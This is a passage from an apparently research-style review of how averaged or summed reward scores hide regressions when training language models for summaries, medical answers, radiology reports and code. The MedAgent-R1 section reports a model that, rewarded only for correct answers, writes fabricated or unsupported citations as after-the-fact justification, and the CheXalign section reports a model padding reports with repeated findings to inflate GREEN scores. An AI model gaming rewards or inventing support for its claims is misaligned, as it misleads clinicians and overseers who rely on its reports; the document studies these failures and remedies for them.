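The experiment also gives good evidence about what caused the loss of faithfulness. The first two trained models in the table differ only in the grader. One was trained with a weak grader, Llama3-8b, and the other with a strong one, Llama3-70b. Both graders received the same prompt and gave one overall rating from 1 to 5. Replacing the weak grader with the strong one turned the loss of faithfulness into a gain, as we would expect if the weak grader caused the loss.

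Asking the strong grader for three separate ratings made almost no difference to the average. Having it check individual sentences and key facts helped much more. This improved all three qualities, including faithfulness, in both the human and the automatic evaluations, even though the total was still a plain average with no special protection for faithfulness. A summary could count as good if its average was at least 80%, so one with a faithfulness score of only 40% would have qualified if its other two scores were perfect.

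### Nearly the same total, very different errors

A further experiment kept the best grades and changed only the training method. The new method, KTO, learns from summaries labeled good or bad one at a time, rather than from pairs of summaries. In the automatic evaluation, this change raised the average score from 0.632 to 0.730 but lowered faithfulness from 0.864 to 0.809.

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
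|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Trained with KTO | 0.809 | 0.593 | 0.788 | 0.730 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.931 | 0.614 | 0.659 | 0.735 |

The two trained models had similar average scores, but 19.1% of the KTO model's sentences contained a factual error, compared with 6.9% of the DPO model's. The averages hid this clear regression. Both models learned from the same grades, so neither the grader nor the way of adding up scores can explain the difference between them. Song and colleagues suggest that methods like KTO concentrate on the weakest quality, which here was conciseness.

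The human annotators didn't rate the KTO model, and they rated the base model as much more concise than the automatic grader did (0.784 compared with 0.450). By their standards, conciseness could have risen by at most 0.216, so the gain in the average was probably smaller than it looks, but the fall in faithfulness doesn't depend on the conciseness scores.

The team also used DPO to train models on one quality at a time. The averages below are the means of the three scores.

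| Quality used in training | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.864 | 0.583 | 0.450 | 0.632 |
| Faithfulness | 0.942 | 0.577 | 0.686 | 0.735 |
| Coverage | 0.846 | 0.640 | 0.438 | 0.641 |
| Conciseness | 0.877 | 0.493 | 0.892 | 0.754 |

The model trained only on conciseness has a higher average score than any other 8-billion-parameter model in the study, including the one trained on all three qualities, but it leaves out more than half of the key facts. Conciseness started low and had the most room to rise, and its 44-point gain outweighs the 9-point loss in coverage in the average.

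These results also show that some qualities conflict much less than others. Training for faithfulness lowered coverage by only 0.6 points, and training for coverage lowered faithfulness by 1.8. The serious conflict was between coverage and conciseness, as one would expect, because covering more usually takes more words.

### Fixing one fault at a time

The same trade-offs appear when a model revises existing summaries. In *ReFeed*, Yun, Oh and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B a document, a summary and a list of the summary's faults, and asked for a better version. An automatic grader produced the list, which covered either one quality (faithfulness, coverage or conciseness) or all three. The table shows changes in percentage points from the original summaries, which scored 78.0 for faithfulness, 46.4 for coverage and 76.4 for conciseness.

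| Target of the revision | Faithfulness | Coverage | Conciseness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | +2.7 | −0.5 | +4.0 | +2.1 |
| Coverage | +2.4 | +15.6 | +2.6 | +6.9 |
| Conciseness | −1.3 | −2.2 | +9.9 | +2.2 |
| Faithfulness (earlier method, DCR) | +3.2 | −3.6 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Faithfulness (earlier method, ACUEval) | +2.8 | −2.6 | +5.5 | +1.9 |
| All three at once | +2.1 | +9.6 | +7.2 | +6.3 |
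| All three, with ReFeed | +4.7 | +13.6 | +7.0 | +8.4 |

Revising for conciseness raised the average by 2.2 points while coverage fell by 2.2. Faithfulness also fell by 1.3 points, but that change was not statistically significant. DCR left the average unchanged because its gain in faithfulness offset its loss of coverage. When a reviser deletes a false sentence, any key facts in it are lost too.

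Revising the summaries to cover more of the key facts improved all their other qualities too, so focusing on one quality doesn't always harm the others. The original summaries left out more than half of the key facts, and the sentences added to supply them were apparently mostly accurate.

ReFeed trains the reviser on about 7,700 examples of a larger model's reasoning about such faults. In these examples, the larger model considers all three qualities together, goes back when fixing one fault would create another, and questions feedback that looks wrong. The team kept an example only if the revised summary had no factual errors, scored at least 50% on each of the other two qualities, and improved on the original in all three.

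That filter probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. When the team applied the same filter but trained a model on simpler reasoning that assumed the feedback was correct, the model did slightly worse than before training. Human annotators also found that ReFeed raised faithfulness from 77.4 to 87.3, coverage from 42.8 to 54.2 and conciseness from 80.6 to 88.7.

### When the sum itself is the problem

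FeedSum's models learned from pairs or labels, so their results don't directly show what happens when GRPO maximizes a sum of scores. Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this with Qwen2.5-7B in *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization*. Their reward gave equal weight to coherence, consistency (their term for faithfulness), fluency and relevance. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, scored the summaries in both training and testing.

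| Summaries of US legislation | Consistency | Fluency | Coherence | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.958 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| GRPO on the sum | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.959 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
| GRPO on a product | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.964 | 0.955 | 0.928 |

Training on the summed reward raised the average score but lowered consistency. The same evaluator supplied the reward and measured the results, which usually makes results look too good, but here it helps identify the cause. Consistency was part of the reward, and the evaluator scored it lower after training. The reward therefore reflected the decline in consistency, but the gain in fluency outweighed it.

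The alternative reward multiplies the scores instead of adding them. Each factor is the score's distance above the lowest in the group of answers, plus 0.1 so that no factor is zero. Suppose one summary is 0.4 above the lowest score on consistency and 0 above it on fluency, and another is 0.2 above the lowest on each. The sums are equal, but the products are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the balanced summary gets the higher reward. The method also adds a reward for suitable length, which may account for some of the improvement.

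The summed reward did not cause this harm on news articles. Consistency rose from 0.820 to 0.903 and the average from 0.879 to 0.922, although fluency fell by 0.01. In both datasets, the quality that scored lowest before training improved most (fluency for legislation, consistency for news). The KTO model's large gain in conciseness fits the same pattern. Faithfulness may therefore be most at risk when it starts out fairly good and another quality has more room to improve.

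### Other recent results

Human preferences are also a kind of total, since a person who picks the better of two summaries weighs many qualities at once. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, measured how training on such preferences changed summaries of Reddit posts. Scores on AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, fell from 84.9 to 73.1 for BART, from 89.6 to 81.5 for GPT-J and from 91.4 to 90.2 for a Llama model. Scores on a second measure, FactCC, also fell for BART and Llama but rose for GPT-J.

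The team then trained models for faithfulness alone, using only pairs of summaries that two automatic measures ranked the same way. Every model improved on AlignScore, and BART reached 94.2. But when ChatGPT judged overall quality, it chose summaries from models trained on human preferences about 60% of the time. Its explanations suggest that it chose them for their extra detail, which the more faithful models had left out to avoid mistakes. Ye and colleagues say the value of that detail depends on what the summary is for.

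Larger models sometimes avoid the trade-off. In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes to imitate good summaries. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, faithfulness rose from 0.81 to 0.84 and an overall "balanced" score stayed at 0.73, but completeness, relevance, fluency and coherence all fell, with the largest drop in coherence, from 4.30 to 4.02. The same training improved all of these scores in the 7-billion-parameter model.

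Giving faithfulness a low weight doesn't always make it worse. *Beyond Overlap Metrics* (Mei, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train a model to summarize conversations. One part of the reward gave 40% of its weight to coverage, 30% to inferring what speakers meant, 20% to faithfulness and 10% to conciseness. That part had 1 of the 2.8 units of total weight, alongside rewards for resembling the reference summary and matching its length, so faithfulness had a nominal share of about 7%. The team still found clear gains in faithfulness on a set of English chat conversations.

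A reward may give no weight to agreement with the source. In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) study models that keep a running summary as they read and use it later to answer questions or continue a conversation. They argue that if the reward depends only on how well the summary predicts the right later answer, a model can succeed with invented text, because many different summaries lead to the same answer. They add a second reward for how much the summary depends on the text it came from. Their complete method beat the alternatives they tested in both factual grounding and usefulness for the later task.

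### How far to trust the scores

Most of these findings depend on automatic grades, which match human judgments only moderately well. Song and colleagues' FeedSum study correlated each of its four kinds of grade with averages of human scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the grades and the human scores ranked the summaries identically.

| Kind of grade | Correlation for individual summaries | Correlation for whole models |
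|---|---|---|
| One overall rating, weak grader | 0.358 | 0.800 |
| One overall rating, strong grader | 0.470 | 0.833 |
| Average of three ratings, strong grader | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Average of counted scores, strong grader | 0.649 | 0.983 |

The best grading method ranks models almost as people do, but it is much less reliable on single summaries. Training depends on the grades for single summaries, because they determine which of two summaries the model becomes more likely to write. The correlations also compare only total scores. A grader could reach a correlation of 0.649 by judging coverage and conciseness well and faithfulness badly, so that figure doesn't measure how accurately the grader detects factual errors.

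Faithfulness is also hard for people to judge. In the human evaluation of ReFeed, three annotators scored 0.63 for agreement when matching key facts to sentences, but only 0.45 when looking for factual errors. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Yun and colleagues also graded the same revised summaries with two different models, and the choice of grader could reverse the result for faithfulness:

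| Revision | Change according to GPT-4o | Change according to Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| For coverage only | +2.4 | −0.4 |
| For conciseness only | −1.3 | +1.9 |
| For each quality in turn | +0.4 | −2.5 |

Changing the grader moved each of these results by about 3 points. Under Llama's scores, revising for each quality in turn caused a regression that was hidden by a 3.0-point rise in the average, while GPT-4o's scores showed no regression. Human ratings of faithfulness barely changed (−0.1).

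The 2-point fall in consistency for the legislation summaries is within that range, and only one evaluator measured it. FeedSum's weak-grader result is also small, but two automatic graders and the human annotators all found a fall. The KTO model's loss of 5.5 points is larger than the differences between these graders, but again only one automatic grader measured it.

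## Evidence from medical text

*MedAgent-R1* (Chen, Zhang and Cai, 2026) reports a large loss of faithfulness in medical question answering, and physicians who checked a sample of the claims largely agreed with the automatic grader. The study is the clearest documented case of a hidden regression because the team measured the total reward, its parts and the errors themselves.

### More correct answers, less support

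Their model, a version of Qwen2.5-7B, can search clinical guidelines, a database of drugs and diseases, and abstracts of research papers. It then writes an evidence summary and gives its answer. Every claim in the summary should cite a numbered search result, so that a clinician can check the reasoning before acting on it.

The team first trained the model to imitate about 38,000 worked examples from larger models, keeping only those that had correct answers and passed a test of how well the evidence supported the claims. They then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of what the evidence summary said.

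Accuracy on four medical benchmarks rose from 69.6% to 74.6%. But on a sample of 800 questions, the share of fabricated claims rose from 16.5% to 31.8%. The team counts a claim as fabricated if it cites nothing or if none of the results it cites supports it. The evidence summaries also matched physicians' lists of the key evidence less closely, and their score fell from 65.1 to 58.7.

The team also had GPT-5.5 rate each response from 0 to 5 on five qualities and averaged the ratings into a "holistic reliability score".

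| Quality | Before GRPO | After GRPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical correctness | 3.78 | 4.38 | +0.60 |
| Relevance | 3.55 | 3.85 | +0.30 |
| Internal consistency | 3.42 | 4.20 | +0.78 |
| Factual support | 3.25 | 2.82 | −0.43 |
| Avoiding overclaiming | 3.10 | 3.00 | −0.10 |
| Average | 3.42 | 3.65 | +0.23 |

The change in the average is

(0.60 + 0.30 + 0.78 − 0.43 − 0.10) / 5 = 1.15 / 5 = 0.23

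Different weights would not easily have revealed the problem. The two qualities that got worse make up two fifths of the total weight, and the total score would still have risen slightly if they had made up two thirds.

The separate ratings do show the loss, but they make it look small. Factual support fell by less than half a point on a five-point scale, while the share of fabricated claims nearly doubled. Someone reading only the five ratings might well have thought the trade-off acceptable.

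This case involves two of the causes discussed earlier. The reward used in training was missing a criterion for support. Compensation occurred only at evaluation, when gains in correctness, relevance and consistency outweighed the loss of support in the average.

### The shortcut

When a model can answer a question correctly from memory, careful research does not increase this reward. The model can give the answer and then write something that looks like a justification.

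One test question is about a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed diabetes and a past heart attack. The model searched once, found a guideline, and correctly recommended metformin with empagliflozin. Only the first of the three claims in its evidence summary came from the guideline. The second was that drugs in empagliflozin's class cut major cardiovascular events by 38% in one trial. The trial found a 14% reduction in such events, and 38% was the reduction in cardiovascular deaths. The answer still earned the full reward, although a doctor who believed the figure would greatly overestimate the benefit.

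The third claim, about the level of kidney function below which the drug is unsuitable, roughly agrees with the official labeling, but it also counts as fabricated because the model hadn't looked it up and cited nothing. So the rise to 31.8% means that more claims can't be verified from the citations, though some of those claims are true.

The team tested whether the model was ignoring its search results by replacing them with results for unrelated questions. The model trained only on correct answers still got 69.4% right. A model trained with a reward for supported claims got 58.5%, which suggests it relied on the evidence much more.

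Two physicians checked 300 cited claims from these two models. They found that 29.9% of the claims from the model trained only on correct answers were unsupported, compared with 5.2% from the other. The sample included extra claims that GPT-5.5 had rejected, so these percentages aren't estimates of the true rates, but the physicians agreed with GPT-5.5 on 91.3% of the claims. In a model with 14 billion parameters, fabrication also rose, from 15.2% to 30.5%, while the reliability score rose from 3.58 to 3.62.

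### Paying for accuracy only when the claims have support

The team's remedy is a gate, which withholds the reward for a correct answer unless every claim has support:

reward = accuracy × gate + 0.2 × search relevance + 0.5 × faithfulness − 0.1 × search cost

Accuracy is 1 or 0. A separate small model estimates the probability that a cited result supports each claim. If every claim scores above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average of those probabilities. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5. Search relevance is the share of searches that found something relevant. Search cost is the number of searches divided by 8, capped at 1, which discourages the model from adding many citations in the hope that one will fit.

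Suppose a model makes three searches, all relevant, and each supported claim scores 0.9. The rewards are as follows.

| Answer | With the gate | Same formula without the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, every claim supported | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| Wrong, every claim supported | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Correct, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | 0.91 |
| Wrong, one claim unsupported | −0.09 | −0.09 |

Without the gate, a correct answer with an invented justification beats a wrong answer with an honest one. The gate reverses that order.

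The model trained with the full reward fabricated 4.7% of its claims and was 75.1% accurate, so it lost no accuracy. Its reliability score was 4.38. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, its safety score was 64.5, compared with 50.5 before GRPO and 51.3 after training on correct answers alone.

| Reward | Accuracy | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 75.1% | 4.7% |
| No gate, but still a reward for faithfulness | 75.0% | 12.8% |
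| No gate and no reward for faithfulness | 74.8% | 28.5% |

Adding a reward for faithfulness accounted for about two thirds of the effect, and the gate accounted for the rest. The version with the faithfulness reward but no gate simply adds faithfulness to accuracy, so its results give some support to using totals. That support is limited because a single unsupported claim makes the faithfulness term negative, however good the other claims are, which provides some protection against compensation even without the gate.

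When the team blanked out the search results, the gated model got only 54.6% of questions right, compared with 67.8% for the model trained on correct answers alone. That difference might matter to a hospital with an unreliable search system. Doubling the weight on faithfulness lowered accuracy to 74.1% and made the model hedge more.

### How GREEN adds up the errors in a radiology report

Radiology is a good place to count errors by category because a radiologist has already written a report for each image in the standard datasets. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare a generated report with the radiologist's and count six kinds of error:

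- a false finding, which the radiologist's report doesn't contain
- a missing finding
- a finding in the wrong place
- a finding with the wrong severity
- a comparison with an earlier scan that the radiologist's report doesn't make
- a missing comparison that describes a change since an earlier scan

The grader also decides whether each error is clinically significant, meaning that it could change the patient's care. The score is then

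GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

A report with no matched findings scores zero. Insignificant errors don't count, and all significant ones count the same.

Because GREEN is a ratio, extra correct findings can hide extra errors. A report with four matched findings and one significant error scores 0.80. A longer report with nine matched findings and two significant errors scores 0.82, although it contains twice as many errors that could affect treatment.

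*Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (Bologna, Wilkens and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratio with a plain count of the errors the same grader found. With GPT-4.1 mini as the grader, the count matched radiologists' own error counts much better than the ratio did (a rank correlation of 0.56 against 0.33). On another dataset, where experts had given each report an overall mark, the ratio matched the experts better than the count did (0.42 against 0.20). The datasets differ in other ways too, but the result makes sense if the ratio measures overall quality fairly well and the number of errors in a report poorly.

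A metric can also agree well with radiologists overall but do little better than chance on one kind of error. *RadRef* (Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues, 2026) tested how often various metrics ranked two reports on the same X-ray in the same order as radiologists did. RadFact, another metric based on a language model, agreed on 72.6% of pairs when the ranking used false and missing findings together. It agreed on 76.9% for false findings alone, but on only 55.8% for missing findings, which is not significantly better than a coin flip. If training made a model leave out more findings, RadFact might not detect the change. GREEN was more even, at 71.4% and 68.5%.

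RadRef, the team's own metric, uses a model to estimate from the X-ray how likely each of 69 findings is, then checks the generated report against those estimates, so it doesn't need a radiologist's report. Its agreement was 69.8% for false findings and 70.2% for missing ones. RadRef can in principle catch a finding that both the generated report and the radiologist's report omit, which no comparison of two texts can do, but it depends on the accuracy of the model's estimates.

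### What happened when GREEN chose the training examples

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GREEN to train CheXagent, a model that writes reports on chest X-rays. The model wrote four reports for each image, and the team used GREEN to pick the best and the worst. They then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which the FeedSum study also used, to make reports like the best one more likely.

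When the team picked the training settings that gave the highest GREEN score, the average report grew from 55.8 words to 140.2. The radiologists' reports averaged 58.4 words. Most of the added text repeated findings the report had already stated, either verbatim or reworded.

Repeating findings could raise the score under this formula. Suppose a report has four matched findings and two significant errors, for a score of 4/6, or 0.67. If it states the four findings twice and the grader counts them again, the score rises to 8/10, or 0.80, though the report is no more accurate and takes longer to read. Hein and colleagues didn't test whether the grader counts repeated findings twice, but double counting would explain what they saw.

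In the training data, the reports chosen by GREEN score were only 6.9% longer on average than the rejected ones, so training greatly exaggerated this difference in length.

The team's correction divides the score by the report's length relative to the radiologist's:

corrected score = GREEN / (length of report / length of radiologist's report)

The division applies only when the generated report is longer. Choosing the settings with this score reduced the average length to 68.7 words. An independent measure of whether reports identify the right conditions rose from 47.9 to 51.4, so the model did learn something useful from GREEN. Using BERTScore instead, a general measure of text similarity that isn't specific to medicine, gave a higher result of 53.7. The team suspects that models exploited GREEN more than BERTScore.

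Longer reports weren't always a fault. Reports from CheXagent-2, a newer model, grew from 46.8 words to 60.9 with GREEN as the judge, which brought them close to the radiologists' average length.

Other radiology metrics fail as rewards in different ways. RadGraph F1 scores a report by the medical terms and relations it shares with the radiologist's report. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that training on RadGraph F1 improved only that score and produced very short reports. *REVA-PO* (2026) warns that a policy can also raise RadGraph F1 by stringing together common medical keywords without forming a coherent report.

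Rewarding wording as well as clinical accuracy may slightly reduce accuracy. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) reports a clinical score of 0.514 when only clinical accuracy was rewarded. Adding a reward for wording lowered that score to 0.510 and raised a wording score from 0.046 to 0.081. The paper treats this as proof that the two goals conflict, but a difference of 0.004 is too small to prove much. Training on accuracy first and wording afterwards gave scores of 0.516 and 0.097, so the order of training may matter more than any conflict.

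### What does it mean when a finding isn't mentioned?

When a chest X-ray checklist doesn't mention fluid around the lungs, there might be none, or nobody might have looked. Vosoughi, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) show in *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph Report Checking* that the choice between these interpretations can change how much a model seems to have improved.

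One model was trained to fill in a checklist of 12 findings from an X-ray. A second model, the checker, then used only the checklist to classify a sentence from a report, such as "No pleural effusion", as right or wrong. The reward for the checklist was 1 if the checker's output agreed with the label for the image, and 0 if not.

For testing, they paired X-rays whose labels differed only on the finding in the sentence. A good checklist leads the checker to accept the sentence for one image and reject it for the other. The main score is

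discrimination = share of true sentences accepted + share of false sentences rejected − 1

Discrimination is another total that can hide worsening errors. According to the checker used in training, it rose by 3.8 percentage points. But false alarms, meaning rejections of true sentences, rose by 12.0 points. Rejections of false sentences must therefore have risen by about 15.8 points, more than offsetting the false alarms. A radiologist using such a system would get more correct warnings but also many more unnecessary ones. The team expected this possibility and reported false alarms separately from the start.

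During training, a program had marked every unmentioned finding as "absent" before the checker read the list, but the first tests left those findings blank. The team therefore tested the same saved checklists with and without the blanks filled in, and added a second checker, the medical model MedGemma, which had not been used in training.

| How the checkers read the lists | Gain, training checker | Rise in false alarms, training checker | Gain, MedGemma |
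|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote them | +3.8 | +12.0 | +7.0 |
| In the training format, with blanks filled in as "absent" | +6.0 | +6.9 | +3.1 |

MedGemma measured nearly twice as much improvement as the training checker with the blanks left alone, and about half as much with them filled in. Neither checker measured a change large enough to rule out chance, but the difference between the two changes was large enough (6.2 points, with a 95% interval from 2.0 to 10.5). A later test on new patients gave a similar difference of 7.7 points.

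Checkers differ in how they treat a blank, meaning a finding the checklist doesn't mention. When a sentence correctly said that such a finding was absent, one small model accepted it 1% of the time, the training checker 64%, MedGemma 79%, and another model 97%. Filling in the blanks made most of the checkers accept nearly all of these sentences, but also most of the false ones, where the finding was present.

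On new patients, MedGemma measured a gain of 11.8 points and a rise in false alarms of 3.4 points. The team had decided in advance that the upper end of the likely range for that rise must not exceed 5 points. It reached 8.8, so they classed the result as a trade-off, not a success. Most of the rise came from one of the three training runs, the one that left the most findings blank.

The team tried to fix this by penalizing blanks, subtracting up to a quarter of a point from the reward. The new models listed all 12 findings every time but showed no detectable gain in telling which findings were present on the X-ray. False alarms grew less according to the training checker but more according to a simple rule that compared the checklist with the sentence.

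All the labels came from a program that read the original reports, so no radiologist checked whether they were right.

### Omissions and inventions in clinical notes

Studies of clinical notes often report omissions and hallucinations separately. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had clinicians check 12,999 sentences from 18 experiments with different prompts and ways of generating notes. They found a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. They brought major errors below published rates for notes written by people by changing the prompts and the workflow.

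The two overall rates combine all 18 experiments, so they can't show whether a change that reduced hallucinations increased omissions. Checking this requires comparing both rates across successive versions. A prompt that tells a model to leave out anything uncertain, for example, could easily reduce hallucinations while increasing omissions.

Omissions also seem to be the more common complaint in daily use. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 comments on AI-generated summaries of patients' records. Most of the feedback was positive, but when the physicians reported inaccuracies, they mentioned missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. Physicians may, however, notice a missing fact they were looking for more readily than a plausible false one.

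Published hallucination rates vary too much to compare one study with another. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a proposed checklist for reporting such studies, cites rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. Such large differences probably reflect different tasks and definitions as well as different models.

### Why one error shouldn't always count as one

In one of the chart summaries, the AI system wrote that a patient had "severe" narrowing of a heart valve when the record listed it as "moderate". This error could lead a doctor to consider the wrong treatment, but a simple count of errors gives it the same weight as a misstated detail that nobody would act on.

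Most errors seem to be harmless. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined summaries of 100 emergency visits and found that individual errors had low potential for harm on average. For *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026), radiologists read 300 altered CT reports, with two readers for each. They recorded 1,582 errors and rated only 29% as clinically significant.

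A count that weights all errors equally can easily mislead. Suppose an update removes ten trivial errors from every hundred reports but adds five missed collapsed lungs. The error count falls by five, even though the model has become much more dangerous.

RadMatch deals with this by sorting findings into four levels: critical, urgent, notable and routine. The level depends partly on why the patient had the scan. If the doctor suspected a blood clot in the lungs, leaving out "no pulmonary embolism" is a critical error, because it leaves the doctor's question unanswered. In another patient's report, the same omission may not matter. The main score counts the errors in the top three levels. Repeating a correct finding doesn't improve the score, because it doesn't remove an error.

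This main score still counts a critical error and a notable one equally, so it could hide a shift from notable errors to critical ones. RadMatch also reports results for critical and urgent findings alone, which would help reveal such a shift.

Grading errors by severity has limits, because experts disagree about which errors are significant. When six radiologists counted the significant errors in the same reports for an earlier dataset, their counts differed by an average of 0.83 per report, according to Ostmeier and colleagues. A small change in the number of significant errors may therefore depend on who did the counting.

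In *RadReason*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a grader to count the same six kinds of error as GREEN. They argue that averaging the six equally lets common, easy errors dominate training, even though rarer ones, such as a wrong comparison with an earlier scan, often have serious consequences. Their method regularly measures how well the grader detects each kind and gives more weight to those it detects worst. This focuses training on the errors that are hardest to detect, which may not be the most harmful.

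Corbière and colleagues compared 13 models that write CT reports with a fixed template that describes a normal scan regardless of the image. Most of the models made more significant errors than the template. They reported some real findings that the template missed, but they added even more unsupported ones. A score that rewarded only real findings would have ranked these models above the template.

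### Taking points off for length

Long answers have been a recurring problem in medical rubric training. HealthBench's original scoring had no general penalty for them, but the later HealthBench Professional has one. According to the slide deck *Provider Education* (2026), an answer loses 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Individual criteria can also subtract up to 10 points for unsafe or harmful content.

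The website LLM Reference lists a raw score of 62.4 for the model GPT-5.6 Terra, with an average answer of 3,618 characters. The adjustment is then

1.47 × (3,618 − 2,000) / 500 ≈ 4.8 points

That leaves about 57.6. The formula in the KMed-31B report, which applies to a different part of HealthBench, subtracts much more, about 3.9 points for every 500 characters.

Even the milder penalty would reverse some results. The small model that the ProRubric team trained on a plain sum gained 5.5 points of rubric coverage while its average answer grew by about 8,700 characters. If the same penalty had applied to that test, the extra length would have lowered the score by nearly 26 points, turning the gain into a loss of about 20, in line with the fall in appropriateness.

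A length penalty can be offset by points earned elsewhere in the total. A model that can earn 2 points by adding 500 characters still raises its total score, whether those characters contain a necessary warning or a list of remote possibilities. The penalty also doesn't reduce the score for false claims in short answers. The recommendation of empagliflozin with the wrong trial result is well under 2,000 characters, so it would lose no points.

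## Evidence from generated code

The usual reward for training code models is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if it fails any (Zhan, Chai and colleagues, 2026, *PreciseCoder*).

A reward for passing tests combines many results, but each test checks only whether the program gives the right output for a certain input. Speed, security and readability in effect have a weight of zero. A program that passes the tests gets the same reward as a good one even if it runs ten times too slowly, lets an attacker read the database or is very hard for other programmers to understand.

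### Measuring each quality separately

Maintainability is how easily someone can read and change the code. Researchers mostly measure it with static analyzers, which inspect code without running it and count problems such as unused variables or deeply nested logic. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reviews these measures and finds weaknesses in all of them. In one study, two standard measures of complexity moved in opposite directions. Ratings by language models aren't a safe substitute, since in another study the models' ratings of Python code had a correlation of only 0.02 with people's ratings.

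Researchers usually measure efficiency by dividing a generated program's running time by that of a good human solution. On one benchmark, GPT-4's programs took 3.12 times as long on average. But running times vary by about 12% between runs of the same program, while the number of instructions the processor executes varies by only 0.03%. A small gain in speed is therefore more convincing if the instruction count also falls.

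Static analyzers are again the quick way to check for security flaws, but the results depend heavily on which analyzer is used. Bandit flagged between 28% and 46% of the generated programs, while CodeQL flagged between 9.1% and 17% of the same programs. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a mathematical prover to confirm 90 vulnerabilities in AI-generated code, and CodeQL found none of them. When the models that wrote the code reviewed 89 of these flawed programs, they recognized 70 as vulnerable, so an inability to recognize vulnerabilities explains few of the flaws.

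BaxBench uses the more direct method of attacking the program. It has models write the server side of web applications, tests whether each one works, and then runs exploits written by experts. According to Kadam, the exploits succeeded on around half of each model's working programs.

### What most studies left out

Kadam's review covers 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, published between July 2021 and October 2026. Most measured whether the code still worked, but only 70 measured any quality other than correctness and the one targeted for improvement. Studies of security, for example, rarely checked whether the code became slower or harder to read.

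The 628 studies contain 737 separate results, and 561 of these are reported improvements in the target quality. The table shows what happened to correctness in those 561.

| Correctness | Results | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 257 | 46% |
| Unchanged | 51 | 9% |
| Mixed | 65 | 12% |
| Worse | 27 | 5% |
| Not reported | 161 | 29% |

Correctness was unchanged, mixed or lower in about a quarter of these results, but it clearly fell in only 27. The 161 results with no report on correctness are a bigger problem, because nobody can tell in how many of them it fell.

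A language model extracted these results, and Kadam reviewed them. An engineer who independently checked a sample disagreed with 20.9% of the recorded directions, so Kadam estimates that the true number of clear falls could be from 11 to 44. The review is good evidence that researchers would often miss a hidden regression, but it doesn't show that such regressions are common.

### Fewer warnings, lower ratings

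Kadam then tested ten techniques on Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4. The techniques included self-criticism, a second reviewer, further training and prompts that ask for good code. Kadam measured correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security separately, and ran every configuration three times.

Many techniques call the model several times, so comparing them with a single attempt is unfair. Kadam therefore mainly compared them with best-of-n sampling, which uses the same number of calls to make independent attempts. It discards programs that fail the example tests and, of the rest, keeps the one with the fewest analyzer warnings, weighted by importance.

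An analyzer feedback loop is the technique most relevant to hidden regressions. Three analyzers inspect the model's program, and the model revises the code after receiving up to three of their warnings. The loop keeps a revision only if it passes the public tests and has fewer warnings. The table shows maintainability issues per thousand lines of code and Claude Opus 5.5's ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Best-of-n and the loop were each limited to four calls.

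| Model | Issues: one attempt | Issues: best of four | Issues: loop | Rating: one attempt | Rating: best of four | Rating: loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 15.3 | 7.8 | 4.30 | 4.73 | 4.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.2 | 21.8 | 11.3 | 3.55 | 3.92 | 3.75 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 26.5 | 19.2 | 10.2 | 3.74 | 4.48 | 3.94 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 28.9 | 20.7 | 10.8 | 3.96 | 4.27 | 3.84 |

The loop left about half as many issues as best-of-four, but the judge rated its code lower on every model. The judge rated the loop's code higher than a single attempt on three of the four models and lower on Gemma 4 26B. On the other three, the loop improved the code, but by less than four calls could have.

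The judge was also one of the models under test, so Kadam added a second judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, which rated the loop below best-of-four on three of the four models. Human ratings were 0.14 points lower for the loop, well within the margin of error of 0.26. There is therefore fairly good evidence that fewer warnings don't mean more readable code, but the evidence that the loop produces less readable code than plain sampling comes mostly from model judges.

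Correctness seemed to suffer more. On HumanEval+, an established set of programming problems, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 96.4% in one attempt and 90.2% with the loop, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 96.1% to 86.1%. But on programming contests held after all four models had finished training, the loop made no difference larger than the margin of error. The models may have seen the HumanEval+ problems in training, or their scores may have been so close to 100% that they could hardly rise. Either way, a single benchmark would have been misleading about how much the loop reduces correctness.

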